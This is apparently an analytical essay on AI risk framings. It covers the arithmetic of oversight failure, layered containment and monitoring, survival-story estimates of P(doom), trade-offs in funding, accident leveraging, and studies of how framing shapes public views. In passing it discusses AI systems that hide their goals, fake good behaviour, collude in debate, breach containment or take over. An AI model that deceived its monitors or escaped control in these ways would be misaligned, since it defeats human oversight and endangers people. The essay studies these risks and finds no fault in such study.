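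Suppose that the chance of oversight failing catastrophically is *r* in each year that humanity has survived so far. The chance of at least one such failure in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 50 years is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 percent, so the risk is about 5 percent. Over 1,000 years the chance of survival falls to about 37 percent and the risk reaches 63 percent. Nobody has measured the yearly risk, so it is worth seeing how the result changes with other values:

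| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | more than 99.9% |

Keeping the total risk below 5 percent over 1,000 years would require a yearly risk below about one in 20,000, so the three philosophers say that lasting oversight must be nearly perfect. They also expect the yearly risk to rise as AI systems become more capable and old safety methods stop working on them.

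Layers of protection make the requirement easier to meet. If containment fails once in 100 attempts and monitoring misses one failure in 100, both fail together only once in 10,000 attempts, provided the failures are unrelated. If a single weakness defeats both, they could fail together in close to one attempt in 100. This is why it made sense for OpenAI's repair after September to add blocks in two independent layers.

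The yearly risk could also fall, because people can use better AI to make AI safer. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon and hopes this will let safeguards keep up with capabilities. If the yearly risk started at 0.1 percent and halved every ten years, the total risk would never exceed about 1.5 percent, however long humanity lasted.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne anticipate this reply. They expect safety to fall behind danger at times, because some new capabilities will arrive before anyone knows how to control them. A few dangerous periods can make the total risk high even if the long stretches between them are safe. If one year in every 50 carried a 2 percent risk and the others carried none, the total risk over 1,000 years would still be about 33 percent.

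They also expect researchers to keep making AI systems more powerful as long as the systems seem safe. The owners of a perfectly controlled system might be able to make it much more useful by controlling it slightly less, and in the long run they may find this hard to resist.

That is the most persuasive part of the case, because it relies on behaviour people can already see. The arithmetic is sound but of little use for the next few decades, when almost everything depends on the size of the yearly risk. It also applies only to failures from which people can't recover. OpenAI's containment failed repeatedly in 2026, and each time people had the chance to repair it. The correct yearly risk for the formula is the chance that a failure becomes permanent before anyone notices or stops it, which should be far smaller than the chance of a breach.

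### Oversight as a temporary measure

Few developers need oversight to last for thousands of years. It could be enough to oversee and contain AI systems until people have something better, such as a reliable way to align them or to check that they are aligned. If oversight had a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, the risk over 20 years would be about 2 percent. Many people would still find that alarming, but it is far below the near-certain failure in the long-run argument. At 1 percent a year, the risk over 20 years would be about 18 percent, so even temporary oversight has to be reliable.

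OpenAI's three stages resemble this plan on the scale of a single model. The company contains a model during training because current research doesn't yet let it rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, and it relies more on alignment after release. But this only weakly supports treating oversight as temporary. OpenAI makes this change partly because a model can't serve the public from a sealed environment, whether or not alignment research has solved its problems by then.

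The plan also depends on people using the time to develop a better method. If successful oversight encourages developers to build more capable systems sooner, they will need that method sooner too, and may reach the limits of oversight before they have it. A funder who supports oversight on these grounds therefore has reason to pay for alignment research as well, and to favour some limit on how fast developers proceed. MIRI would go further and stop frontier development until the method is ready. At that point the loss-of-control framing no longer leads to a separate set of remedies, because oversight and containment are worth most when combined with the remedies of the other framings.

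Even so, developers have practical reasons to start with oversight. They can install a barrier or an alarm in weeks, and it can help with dangers that nobody has diagnosed. Monitoring also shows alignment researchers many of the failures they need to explain, which they would otherwise never see.

### Whether losing control is always bad

Official definitions of loss of control don't specify what AI systems do with the control they gain. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish losing autonomy from losing control. People lose autonomy if AI systems become so dominant that nobody can make meaningful choices about their own life. They lose control if AI systems rule politically but leave people a good deal of freedom in private. The philosophers count the loss of autonomy as an existential risk, but not "mere loss of control". In one of their happier scenarios, AI systems run the world's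 government while people flourish.

Davidson's view that an aligned AI might govern better than people do has a similar implication. Carlsmith was much less hopeful and assigned a 95 percent probability to the catastrophe premise, though he was considering systems that had taken power in ways nobody intended. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* takes the intermediate position that a permanent loss of control won't always lead to extinction or catastrophe, but the result will probably be worse than it could have been.

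The loss-of-control framing lets people prepare for a loss of control without knowing what goals the AI systems would have. But they can't judge how bad it would be without considering what the systems would do afterwards, which depends on those goals. This affects priorities, because an expensive barrier might be a poor use of money if most losses of control would be harmless, while even a small reduction in their probability would be very valuable if most would end in catastrophe.

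Uncertainty about an AI system's goals is a reason to keep control for now. A country that lets a system make decisions can take back that power if the system governs badly, but only if it has kept the ability to do so; otherwise, it has to be right about the system before it delegates. This argument weakens as people get better at verifying what a system will do, and it supports reversible delegation much more than it supports having people make every decision themselves.

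### When people give up control willingly

The ability to stop relying on an AI system is hardest to protect when nobody wants to use it. For example, a hospital might let an AI system schedule its staff, order its medicines and decide which patients to see first. The system might do exactly what the managers ask, and do it well. Over ten years, the employees who knew how to do this work might leave, and the hospital might not replace them. Switching the system off would then endanger patients, even though the off switch still worked.

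OpenAI's kind of oversight would detect nothing wrong here, because its monitors look for unauthorised access, stolen data and attempts to defeat safeguards, and the hospital authorised everything its system did. Under the European definition, the managers may not have lost control, since they can still direct the system and shut it down. The Safety Report's phrase about extreme cost fits this case better, but its definition also requires the system to be operating outside anyone's control, and the managers would say they control it.

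Halting a system is least disruptive while few people depend on it. Control Room covers OpenAI's research work, where a sudden stop wastes time and money. Stopping a model that millions of people rely on would also disrupt their work, and whoever had the authority to do it would face pressure to wait. In OpenAI's own stages, this dependence begins when employees start using a model in their ordinary work. At that point, OpenAI gives the model access to the internet and to the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, but accepts it because a model without access to anything is not much use.

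Preventing people from willingly surrendering control to AI systems would require measures other than alarms and barriers. A regulator could require hospitals and power companies to show that they can run for a week without their AI systems, and to keep enough trained people to do it. It could also count how often managers overrule a system's advice, though a low number might only mean that the advice was good. These measures would cost money every year with no visible benefit, and an organisation under competitive pressure would be tempted to drop them. Someone who takes the loss-of-control framing seriously would have to pay for them anyway, because even a tested off switch protects people only if they can manage without the system it turns off.

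## Calculating what an intervention is worth under each framing

Backup staff for hospitals, interpretability research and campaigns for a halt to frontier AI all compete for limited money and attention. A funder choosing between them has to estimate how much risk each would remove and what it would cost. The framing affects how likely the funder thinks each kind of failure is. It also affects whether the funder should multiply those probabilities or add them, which can change which intervention looks best.

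### Four survival stories

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps that lead to catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask how humanity might survive AI for the next few thousand years. They start from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of four "survival stories", one of those two claims turns out to be false:

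- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some systems do aim to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The bar for alignment is low here. A powerful system that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone would count as aligned, even if it did nothing its developers wanted.

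The stories imply different strategies. If a technical plateau is coming, nobody needs to stop AI from destroying humanity, and safety researchers should work on lesser harms such as misinformation. If a ban is the best hope, campaigners should be ready to use AI accidents to win support for one. Under the alignment story, technical research is valuable, but so is treating AI systems well, perhaps even giving them rights, so that they have less reason to fight people for control. Under the oversight story, it is valuable to develop better tools for catching and disabling dangerous systems, but this may be hard to combine with treating the same systems as partners.

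People who hold the goal-and-power framing will usually put most of their hope in alignment, although MIRI, which proposes a halt, hopes for a cultural plateau. The loss-of-control framing fits the oversight story. The selection framing has no corresponding story. The paper treats competition mainly as an obstacle, because it makes a ban hard to agree on and would push AI companies to replace a harmless but useless system with one they could exploit.

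### Multiplying the chances of failure

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, so AI destroys humanity only if all of them fail. They calculate the probability of this, which they call P(doom), by multiplying the chances that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. They do this for several imaginary people. Each story's percentage is its chance of saving humanity if the stories above it fail.

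| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| P(doom) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, the four layers fail with probabilities of 90, 80, 50 and 60 percent, so the probability that all four fail is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216.

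Multiplying the layers' chances of failing magnifies disagreements about them. The pessimist and the strong optimist differ by a factor of nine on each of the four layers, but by a factor of 6,561 on the final risk. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is far too confident and that the risk is at least 5 percent. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance of succeeding has to give alignment and oversight a combined 75 percent chance of succeeding if both plateaus fail, just to get the risk down to 5 percent.

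Another reason to distrust the 0.01 percent is that the argument behind it may be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability is suspect when the argument for it is much more likely to be flawed than the disaster is to happen. Suppose the strong optimist is 99 percent sure of this method and would put the risk at 10 percent if the method is wrong. The overall risk is then about 0.11 percent, eleven times the figure in the table, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the chance that the method is wrong.

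### What ten more points would buy

The best strategy, according to Cappelen and colleagues, depends on how likely each story is and on how much people can change that. They don't calculate the value of changing it, but their table makes this easy. Suppose an intervention raises one story's chance of success by ten percentage points. This is how many points of risk it would remove:

| Ten more points on | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
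|---|---|---|
| A ban (cultural plateau) | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| Alignment | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Oversight | 3.6 | 5.3 |

Each supporter's favourite layer ranks first. This method will always produce that result because, as with Carlsmith's premises, a ten-point cut in a layer's probability of failure reduces the overall risk most when that layer is the least likely to fail.

But the top-ranked interventions win narrowly, so differences in cost can easily reverse the order. Someone who favours alignment should fund oversight instead if ten points on alignment cost over 20 percent more than ten points on oversight. Someone who favours the cultural plateau framing should switch from the ban to alignment if the ban costs about 14 percent more, but nobody can estimate the price of a worldwide ban that precisely.

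The favoured intervention's advantage also depends on measuring progress in percentage points. If the same money would cut any layer's chance of failure by a tenth of its current value, every intervention would cut the total risk by a tenth, so none would have an advantage. If progress is cheapest on the layers that have received the least work, the favoured intervention could rank last.

The cultural plateau fan doubts that alignment will work, but a ten-point improvement in alignment removes more risk for them (6.0 points) than for the alignment fan (4.3 points), because they have less faith in the other layers. The layers also partly substitute for one another. For the alignment fan, a ten-point improvement in oversight removes 3.6 points of risk on its own, but only 2.9 after a ten-point improvement in alignment.

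### Missing stories and disputed numbers

The calculation includes only the survival stories that somebody has thought of. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025), a reply to the paper, argues that the calculation may therefore overestimate the risk. For example, it omits a world with many superhuman AI systems in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Arguments like Carlsmith's can underestimate the risk because they leave out other routes to catastrophe, and Carlsmith called estimates from his premises lower bounds.

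Dung suggests using both methods, one for an upper bound and the other for a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's original 5 percent by 2070, for example, can hardly accept the strong optimist's 0.01 percent over thousands of years. The exception is someone who expects AI rulers to leave people mostly free in their private lives, which Cappelen and colleagues don't count as doom.

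In a joint response to the critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept the world of many rival systems as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound on the risk. They doubt that the bound is far too high, because they think their list covers most of the plausible ways to survive. Leaving out the fifth story hardly matters for choosing between interventions. If it had a 30 percent chance of saving humanity when the others failed, the alignment fan's risk would drop from 21.6 to 15.1 percent, and every intervention would lose 30 percent of its value, so their order would stay the same. The omission matters more to a funder deciding between AI and, say, pandemics.

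*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests replacing the single number with two measures, belief and plausibility. Roughly, belief is how far the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility is how far the evidence leaves it open. A wide gap between them shows how little anyone knows, which a single best guess would hide.

Svarc's *Defending Alignment* disputes one of the inputs, arguing that Cappelen and colleagues give little reason to expect alignment to fail because conflicting goals need not lead to destruction. Countries also have conflicting goals and seek power, but they do not inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because their power is comparable, and people may be unable to deter much stronger AI systems.

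If Svarc is right and alignment has, for example, an 80 percent chance of success, the alignment fan's risk falls to 8.6 percent. Raising alignment's chance by ten points would still cut the risk by 4.3 points, but raising oversight's chance by ten would cut it by only 1.4 points instead of 3.6. Optimism about alignment therefore weakens the case for the other interventions more than the case for alignment research, unless the last few points of alignment are especially hard to gain.

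### Whether safeguards fail together

The alignment fan gives oversight a 40 percent chance of working if alignment has already failed. This is easy to confuse with the chance that oversight would work in general. Systems whose alignment has failed may be hiding their goals, which would also make them harder to catch. If oversight had only a 10 percent chance of working in that case, the alignment fan's risk would be 32.4 percent. Raising alignment's chance of success by ten points would then remove 6.5 points of risk, while raising oversight's by ten would still remove 3.6.

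People can also be uncertain about all the layers for the same reason. Suppose someone thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right. Each layer, taken separately, then has a 50 percent chance of working, as it does for the moderate optimist. But the average risk is 33 percent instead of 6.25 percent, because all the layers are weak at once if the pessimist is right. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, also argues that someone with no idea which possibility to favour should have a higher P(doom) than one might first suppose, because of how the layers relate to each other.

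Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses among seven alignment techniques. For each technique, they asked which of seven conditions could defeat it. One condition was a sudden jump in capabilities, and another was a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. They relied on theory and earlier research and did no experiments of their own. Three techniques had nearly all their weaknesses in common:

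- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they like.
- The same method with an AI system giving the ratings.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

These are also the cheapest to use, because they fit the way companies already train models.

Two other techniques complement each other better. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. This could expose a model that is faking good behaviour, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds and adjusts the internal activity linked to a trait such as honesty. It isn't vulnerable to collusion, but it might fail if the model learned to deceive early on. Every technique on the list except Scientist AI, including these two, could fail if a model learns dangerous lessons from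 its alignment training. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing goals, but using it would probably mean a large loss in performance.

Dung and Mai conclude that funders should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with the usual weaknesses. If an existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, adding another that fails in the same cases leaves the risk at 10 percent, while adding one that fails half the time, independently of the first, cuts it to 5 percent.

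They call their analysis exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring, so it can't show whether oversight would catch what alignment misses. They do think monitoring is promising because it works so differently. For someone who favors alignment, this means that the ten points of oversight have to come from tools that work on deceptive systems, because a monitor that works well only on honest models adds almost nothing if alignment has failed.

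### When the dangers are separate

Multiplying also assumes that one success is enough, so the risk in the table would be zero if alignment were certain to work. Kulveit and colleagues would disagree, since they think competition could disempower people even if AI is aligned.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, makes a similar objection to the technical plateau. She uses the distinction between decisive and accumulative risks from Kasirzadeh (2024), *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as an open AI takeover. An accumulative risk builds up as smaller harms weaken society, until a shock makes it collapse. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, in which no single bank tries to wreck the system but years of shrinking cash reserves leave it fragile. Fairly modest AI systems, used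 everywhere, might weaken society in the same way even if progress in AI had stopped.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that they wouldn't call a situation a technical plateau if modest systems could destroy humanity over hundreds of years. This preserves their definition, but anyone who accepts Vredenburgh's point then has to give the technical plateau a lower probability.

If there are separate routes to disaster, a funder should add their probabilities, and closing one route leaves the others open. An example with invented numbers shows what changes. Suppose the total risk is 20 percent and comes from two sources, misaligned AI systems that seek power and competition that pushes people aside. Someone with the goal-and-power framing attributes 16 points to misalignment and 4 to competition. Someone with the selection framing reverses the split. The same budget could pay for either of two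 programmes:

- Alignment research cuts the risk from misalignment by 25 percent and the risk from competition by 5 percent.
- Competition policy cuts the risk from competition by 25 percent and the risk from misalignment by 10 percent, because developers under less pressure can take more care.

If misalignment accounts for 16 points, alignment research removes a quarter of 16 and a twentieth of 4, or 4.2 points in total. The other results follow in the same way:

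| Points of risk removed | Misalignment 16, competition 4 | Misalignment 4, competition 16 | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Competition policy | 2.6 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Competition policy without its effect on misalignment | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Half the budget on each programme | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.25 |

The framing makes a much bigger difference here. Alignment research is worth about 60 percent more than policy under the goal-and-power framing, while policy is worth more than twice as much as alignment research under the selection framing. Most people should not be sure of either framing, so they need a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

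The usual rule is to maximise expected value, which weights each result by its probability. At even odds, policy scores 3.5 points and alignment research scores 3.0. Alignment research scores higher only for someone more than about 62 percent confident in the goal-and-power framing's split.

A more cautious funder might compare the worst cases. Policy removes at least 2.6 points whichever framing is right, while alignment research might remove only 1.8, so policy is again the better choice.

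Another rule is to minimise regret, the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. Policy falls short by 1.6 points if misalignment is the main danger, while alignment research falls short by 2.6 points if competition is, so this rule also favours policy.

The results under all three rules depend on competition policy's 10 percent effect on misalignment. Without that effect, alignment research scores higher than competition policy on expected value (3.0 to 2.5) and in the worst case (1.8 to 1.0), and its largest regret is smaller (2.2 points to 3.2). The confidence needed to favor it drops from 62 percent to 41 percent. Two people who are equally unsure about the framings could therefore disagree about what to fund because they disagree about whether developers under less competitive pressure would build safer systems. Amodei's case for pacing relies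 on an effect of this kind, and researchers have a better chance of measuring it than the share of doom that comes from competition.

Dividing the budget equally removes at least 3.1 points in either case, more than either programme alone removes in its worst case. Its largest regret is also lower, at 1.3 points. A funder who cares only about expected value would still put everything into policy. However, the first million dollars spent on a programme usually achieves more than the hundredth, which favours dividing the money. It could also be worth paying to find out which split is right. At even odds, a funder who knew before choosing would remove 4.3 points on average, 0.8 more than one who had to guess.

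### When preventing accidents makes a ban less likely

An intervention can also have harmful side effects. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody stops AI development. By 2040, companies have built a stronger system that can get past the old safeguards, and it destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research in time.

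Most safety work aims to prevent accidents. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who hope for a ban should work on "accident leveraging", which means raising the chance that an accident or a near miss leads to a ban. Such people may also have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for harm afterwards over laws that require a licence before release, because licensing is more likely to prevent accidents. They should also blame the industry as a whole rather than a few bad companies.

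Cappelen and colleagues don't claim that people should let any particular accident happen, since stopping it prevents the harm it would do and may barely affect the chance of a ban. They add that to lead to a ban, an accident would have to be large enough to alarm people without ending civilisation, be clearly caused by AI, and have no easy fix.

The historical evidence is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island made nuclear plants much harder to build in the United States, although it injured nobody. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has given them up. And no ban or slowdown that followed an accident has lasted anything close to a thousand years.

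The table shows roughly how serious the conflict is. Suppose accident prevention adds ten percentage points to oversight's chance of success but makes a ban less likely. For the cultural plateau fan, prevention does more harm than good only if the chance of a ban falls by more than about 9 points, from 30 percent to 21. For the alignment fan, the chance would have to fall by 16 points, from 20 percent to 4, and a single safeguard is unlikely to lower it that much.

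The incidents of 2026 were a small test of accident leveraging. They led to a planned regulator in Australia, a proposed kill-switch law in the United States and Amodei's call for pacing, but no ban. OpenAI treated its breaches as containment failures it could repair. Small accidents are usually hard to leverage because a company can nearly always point to something it has since fixed.

Critics have mostly objected on ethical grounds. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may be unnecessary. Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who enforces safety rules loosely in the hope of an accident. Such a regulator would use the victims merely as a means to help others. She argues that if regulators refuse to do this, humanity's survival depends largely on luck.

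Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. They want campaigners to be ready when one happens, though they concede that leveraging might make accidents more likely. Their reply is a good defence of most of their proposal, but not of choosing a legal regime partly because it prevents fewer accidents. A lawmaker who did that would be close to Vredenburgh's regulator.

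Sterri and Skjelbred also have a practical worry that there may be no warning, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was strong enough to win. The incidents of 2026 show that some systems give warnings, but not that the most dangerous ones will. Vredenburgh adds that accumulative risks may cause no visible accidents until it is too late, just as banks with thin reserves seemed fine until the financial crisis. She would rather test society's resilience in advance, as central banks now stress-test banks.

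People might also reason their way to a ban on dangerous AI without waiting for an accident. One argument for a ban is the precautionary principle, roughly that nobody should choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh doubts that this principle would lead to a ban, because each new model adds only a little risk and brings clear benefits, so a government judging one model at a time would never stop development. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem. But they think that in principle each decision should also take into account the later development it makes more likely, and that at some point the accumulated risk would be high enough to require a ban.

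Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger over lost jobs rather than anger over accidents. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch, and unions could organise across borders. They suggest that people who want a ban might support faster automation for now, so that the shock is big enough to mobilise workers. They admit this could backfire by bringing authoritarians to power or by giving more skilled and desperate people a reason to misuse AI.

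Cappelen and colleagues find little precedent for unrest stopping a technology. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery. But New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under an old law inspired by similar worries. Unrest in one country also does little to change policy in another, and an economy that has automated quickly would find it harder to give AI up.

Sterri and Skjelbred also argue that campaigners who did nothing to prevent an accident will have trouble getting anyone to listen to them afterwards. Campaigners who want a ban therefore have a selfish reason to support prevention too, which reduces the conflict between prevention and leveraging. They can still prepare for the accidents that happen anyway by drafting the law in advance and arranging for independent investigators to establish the cause.

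## What surveys and experiments show about framings and priorities

Campaigners who draft a law before an accident are counting on people to want that law when they hear about the accident. That may depend on how someone describes the accident to them. Researchers who study such effects measure how worried people are, which remedy they prefer, or what they do. Most experiments on AI measure only worry, which may not predict the other two. A frightening article could make readers more worried about AI without changing their views on regulation, and people who favour regulation may never write to a politician about it.

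### Crime as a beast or a virus

The clearest test of whether a description changes people's choice of remedy comes from research on metaphor, not AI. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) let people propose their own remedies, whereas the disease problem offered two fixed programmes. They first asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal virus or a literal wild beast. Everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, while everyone who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it.

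They then gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and the other described it as a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students wrote down what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and jails, and social reform, such as better schools and more jobs. Among students who read about a beast, 74 percent proposed enforcement, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus.

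In later experiments with online participants, a single word in the opening sentence was enough to produce the effect. The effect disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence, and when people only gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next.

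Only 3 percent of the students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the crime statistics. In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the metaphor affected even people who couldn't remember it. So asking people why they prefer a remedy is a poor way to find out whether a framing influenced them.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments and found no effect of metaphor. They added a neutral version of the report, which called crime simply a problem, and versions without the original's other figurative phrases, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". The largest experiment had 1,026 participants. Two of the experiments also asked for opinions beforehand, and in both, people moved towards enforcement after reading the report, whichever version they read. They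 may have been responding sensibly to new information, since the first question was about large cities in general and the second was about a city where crime had risen sharply.

In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky blamed the classification of one of the five policies that participants could choose. Both teams had counted neighbourhood watch programmes as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people had rated these programmes at 59 in 2011 but only 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified them as reform and combined data from Steen's largest experiment with data from a new one of their own. They found the expected effect, but at about 4 percentage points it was much smaller than before.

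This table gives the share of people who favoured enforcement. The figures for the last-sentence experiment and for Steen's come from the published counts.

| Experiment | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, synonym task only | 64% | 65% |
| 2011, one word, choosing what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| 2011, the same choice, metaphor in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |
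| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment, first choice | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, combined data, neighbourhood watch counted as reform | 34% | 30% |
| 2015, choice between street patrols and education | 61% | 53% |

The recount is well justified, but the finding is fragile because reclassifying one answer reverses it. Under the old count, the combined data showed an effect in the wrong direction. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment without the neighbourhood watch option (last row). The result just reached statistical significance, but they tested only whether people chose the option matching their metaphor more than half the time. In a direct comparison of two groups of about 260 people each, the gap of 7.6 points has a margin of error of roughly 8.5 points, so it could be due to chance.

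*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) found the effect among 115 students and graduates in Germany, but only after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. When Christmann and Göhring counted those answers as in the original study, the effect was no longer significant.

A metaphor can probably change some people's choice of remedy, but only by a few percentage points and only under some conditions. Political allegiance matters more. When people in the 2015 study chose between patrols and education, 71 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats chose patrols. That 22-point gap is nearly three times the gap between people who read different metaphors.

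These results suggest that a single word such as "rogue" in a news story about an AI agent would have a small effect on which remedy readers prefer. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a full framing of AI risk, which also includes claims about causes. For example, learning that a company ignored warnings about its monitoring gives readers a reason to favour regulation that a metaphor would not give them.

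### What makes people more worried about AI

Critics of the AI safety movement often argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

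Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

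This is good evidence that people can worry about both. It doesn't settle whether attention to one takes resources from the other, because people can rate every danger highly without having to divide a limited budget among them. Hoes and Gilardi's first two studies also included questions about a petition or AI policy, but their article reports only the ratings of dangers and benefits.

Changing the vocabulary alone seems to do much less than changing the message. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans several pages to read about either recommendation systems or the models behind chatbots. Half read versions that described the systems in human terms, such as how they "think" and make decisions, while the rest read about the "mechanisms" behind them. The researchers then asked about the risk of losing control of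 AI, its effects on jobs and society, the value of safety testing, and who was to blame when AI did harm. The human terms had little or no effect on the answers.

Another 97 people read articles warning that AI could be catastrophic, and their views changed substantially. So people can change their minds in one sitting, and the lack of an effect in the main groups must have another explanation.

This is mildly reassuring for an author who leaves out the words "goal" and "power" to avoid a dispute, because ordinary readers may respond much more to the warning than to its wording. But Hou and colleagues used neutral explanatory articles, not arguments about risk, and nobody has shown that the same holds when an author removes "goal" from an argument about AI catastrophe. They also point out that small effects could build up as people encounter the same language repeatedly.

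### What the news emphasises

Much of that repeated exposure comes from the news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos) studied 12,385 English-language articles from 2022 to 2024 that reported harms or risks from AI. The articles came from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. A language model sorted the reported harms into seven categories, and one article could fall into several.

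Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45 percent of South African articles and 37 percent of American ones, but only 25 percent of Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious people was most prominent in Australia, at 39 percent, and least in the United States, at 31 percent. Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency, which formed a single category, came last at about 9 percent overall. This category is closest to the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so most readers will have seen little about it.

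Coverage also differed by the political leaning of American outlets. Misuse appeared in 43 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36 percent from left-leaning ones. For social, economic and environmental harms, the figures were 26 and 37 percent. Discrimination appeared in 36 percent of right-leaning outlets' articles and 25 percent of left-leaning outlets', partly because right-leaning outlets reported that AI systems were biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, so the two groups' readers could agree that AI discriminates but want opposite corrections.

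The difference in how outlets covered AI safety failures matters more for catastrophic risk. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about inadequate systems with crude guardrails that users could easily break. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about systems so capable that they might escape control or wipe out humanity. The first kind of story suggests making AI more reliable, while the second suggests limiting what developers build.

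Allaham and colleagues studied what outlets published, not how readers responded. They could retrieve the text of fewer than one in five of their selected articles, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free news. Their categories mostly describe harms instead of causes, so an article about lost jobs could be categorized the same way whether its writer blamed a race between companies, careless employers or nobody.

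### Which messages and policies people prefer

People can worry about AI without treating it as a priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet when people in five countries ranked the problems facing them, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

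Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales, this method forces people to choose.

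Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last overall. In the detailed results, existential risk came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the paper's summary it performed worst in every demographic group.

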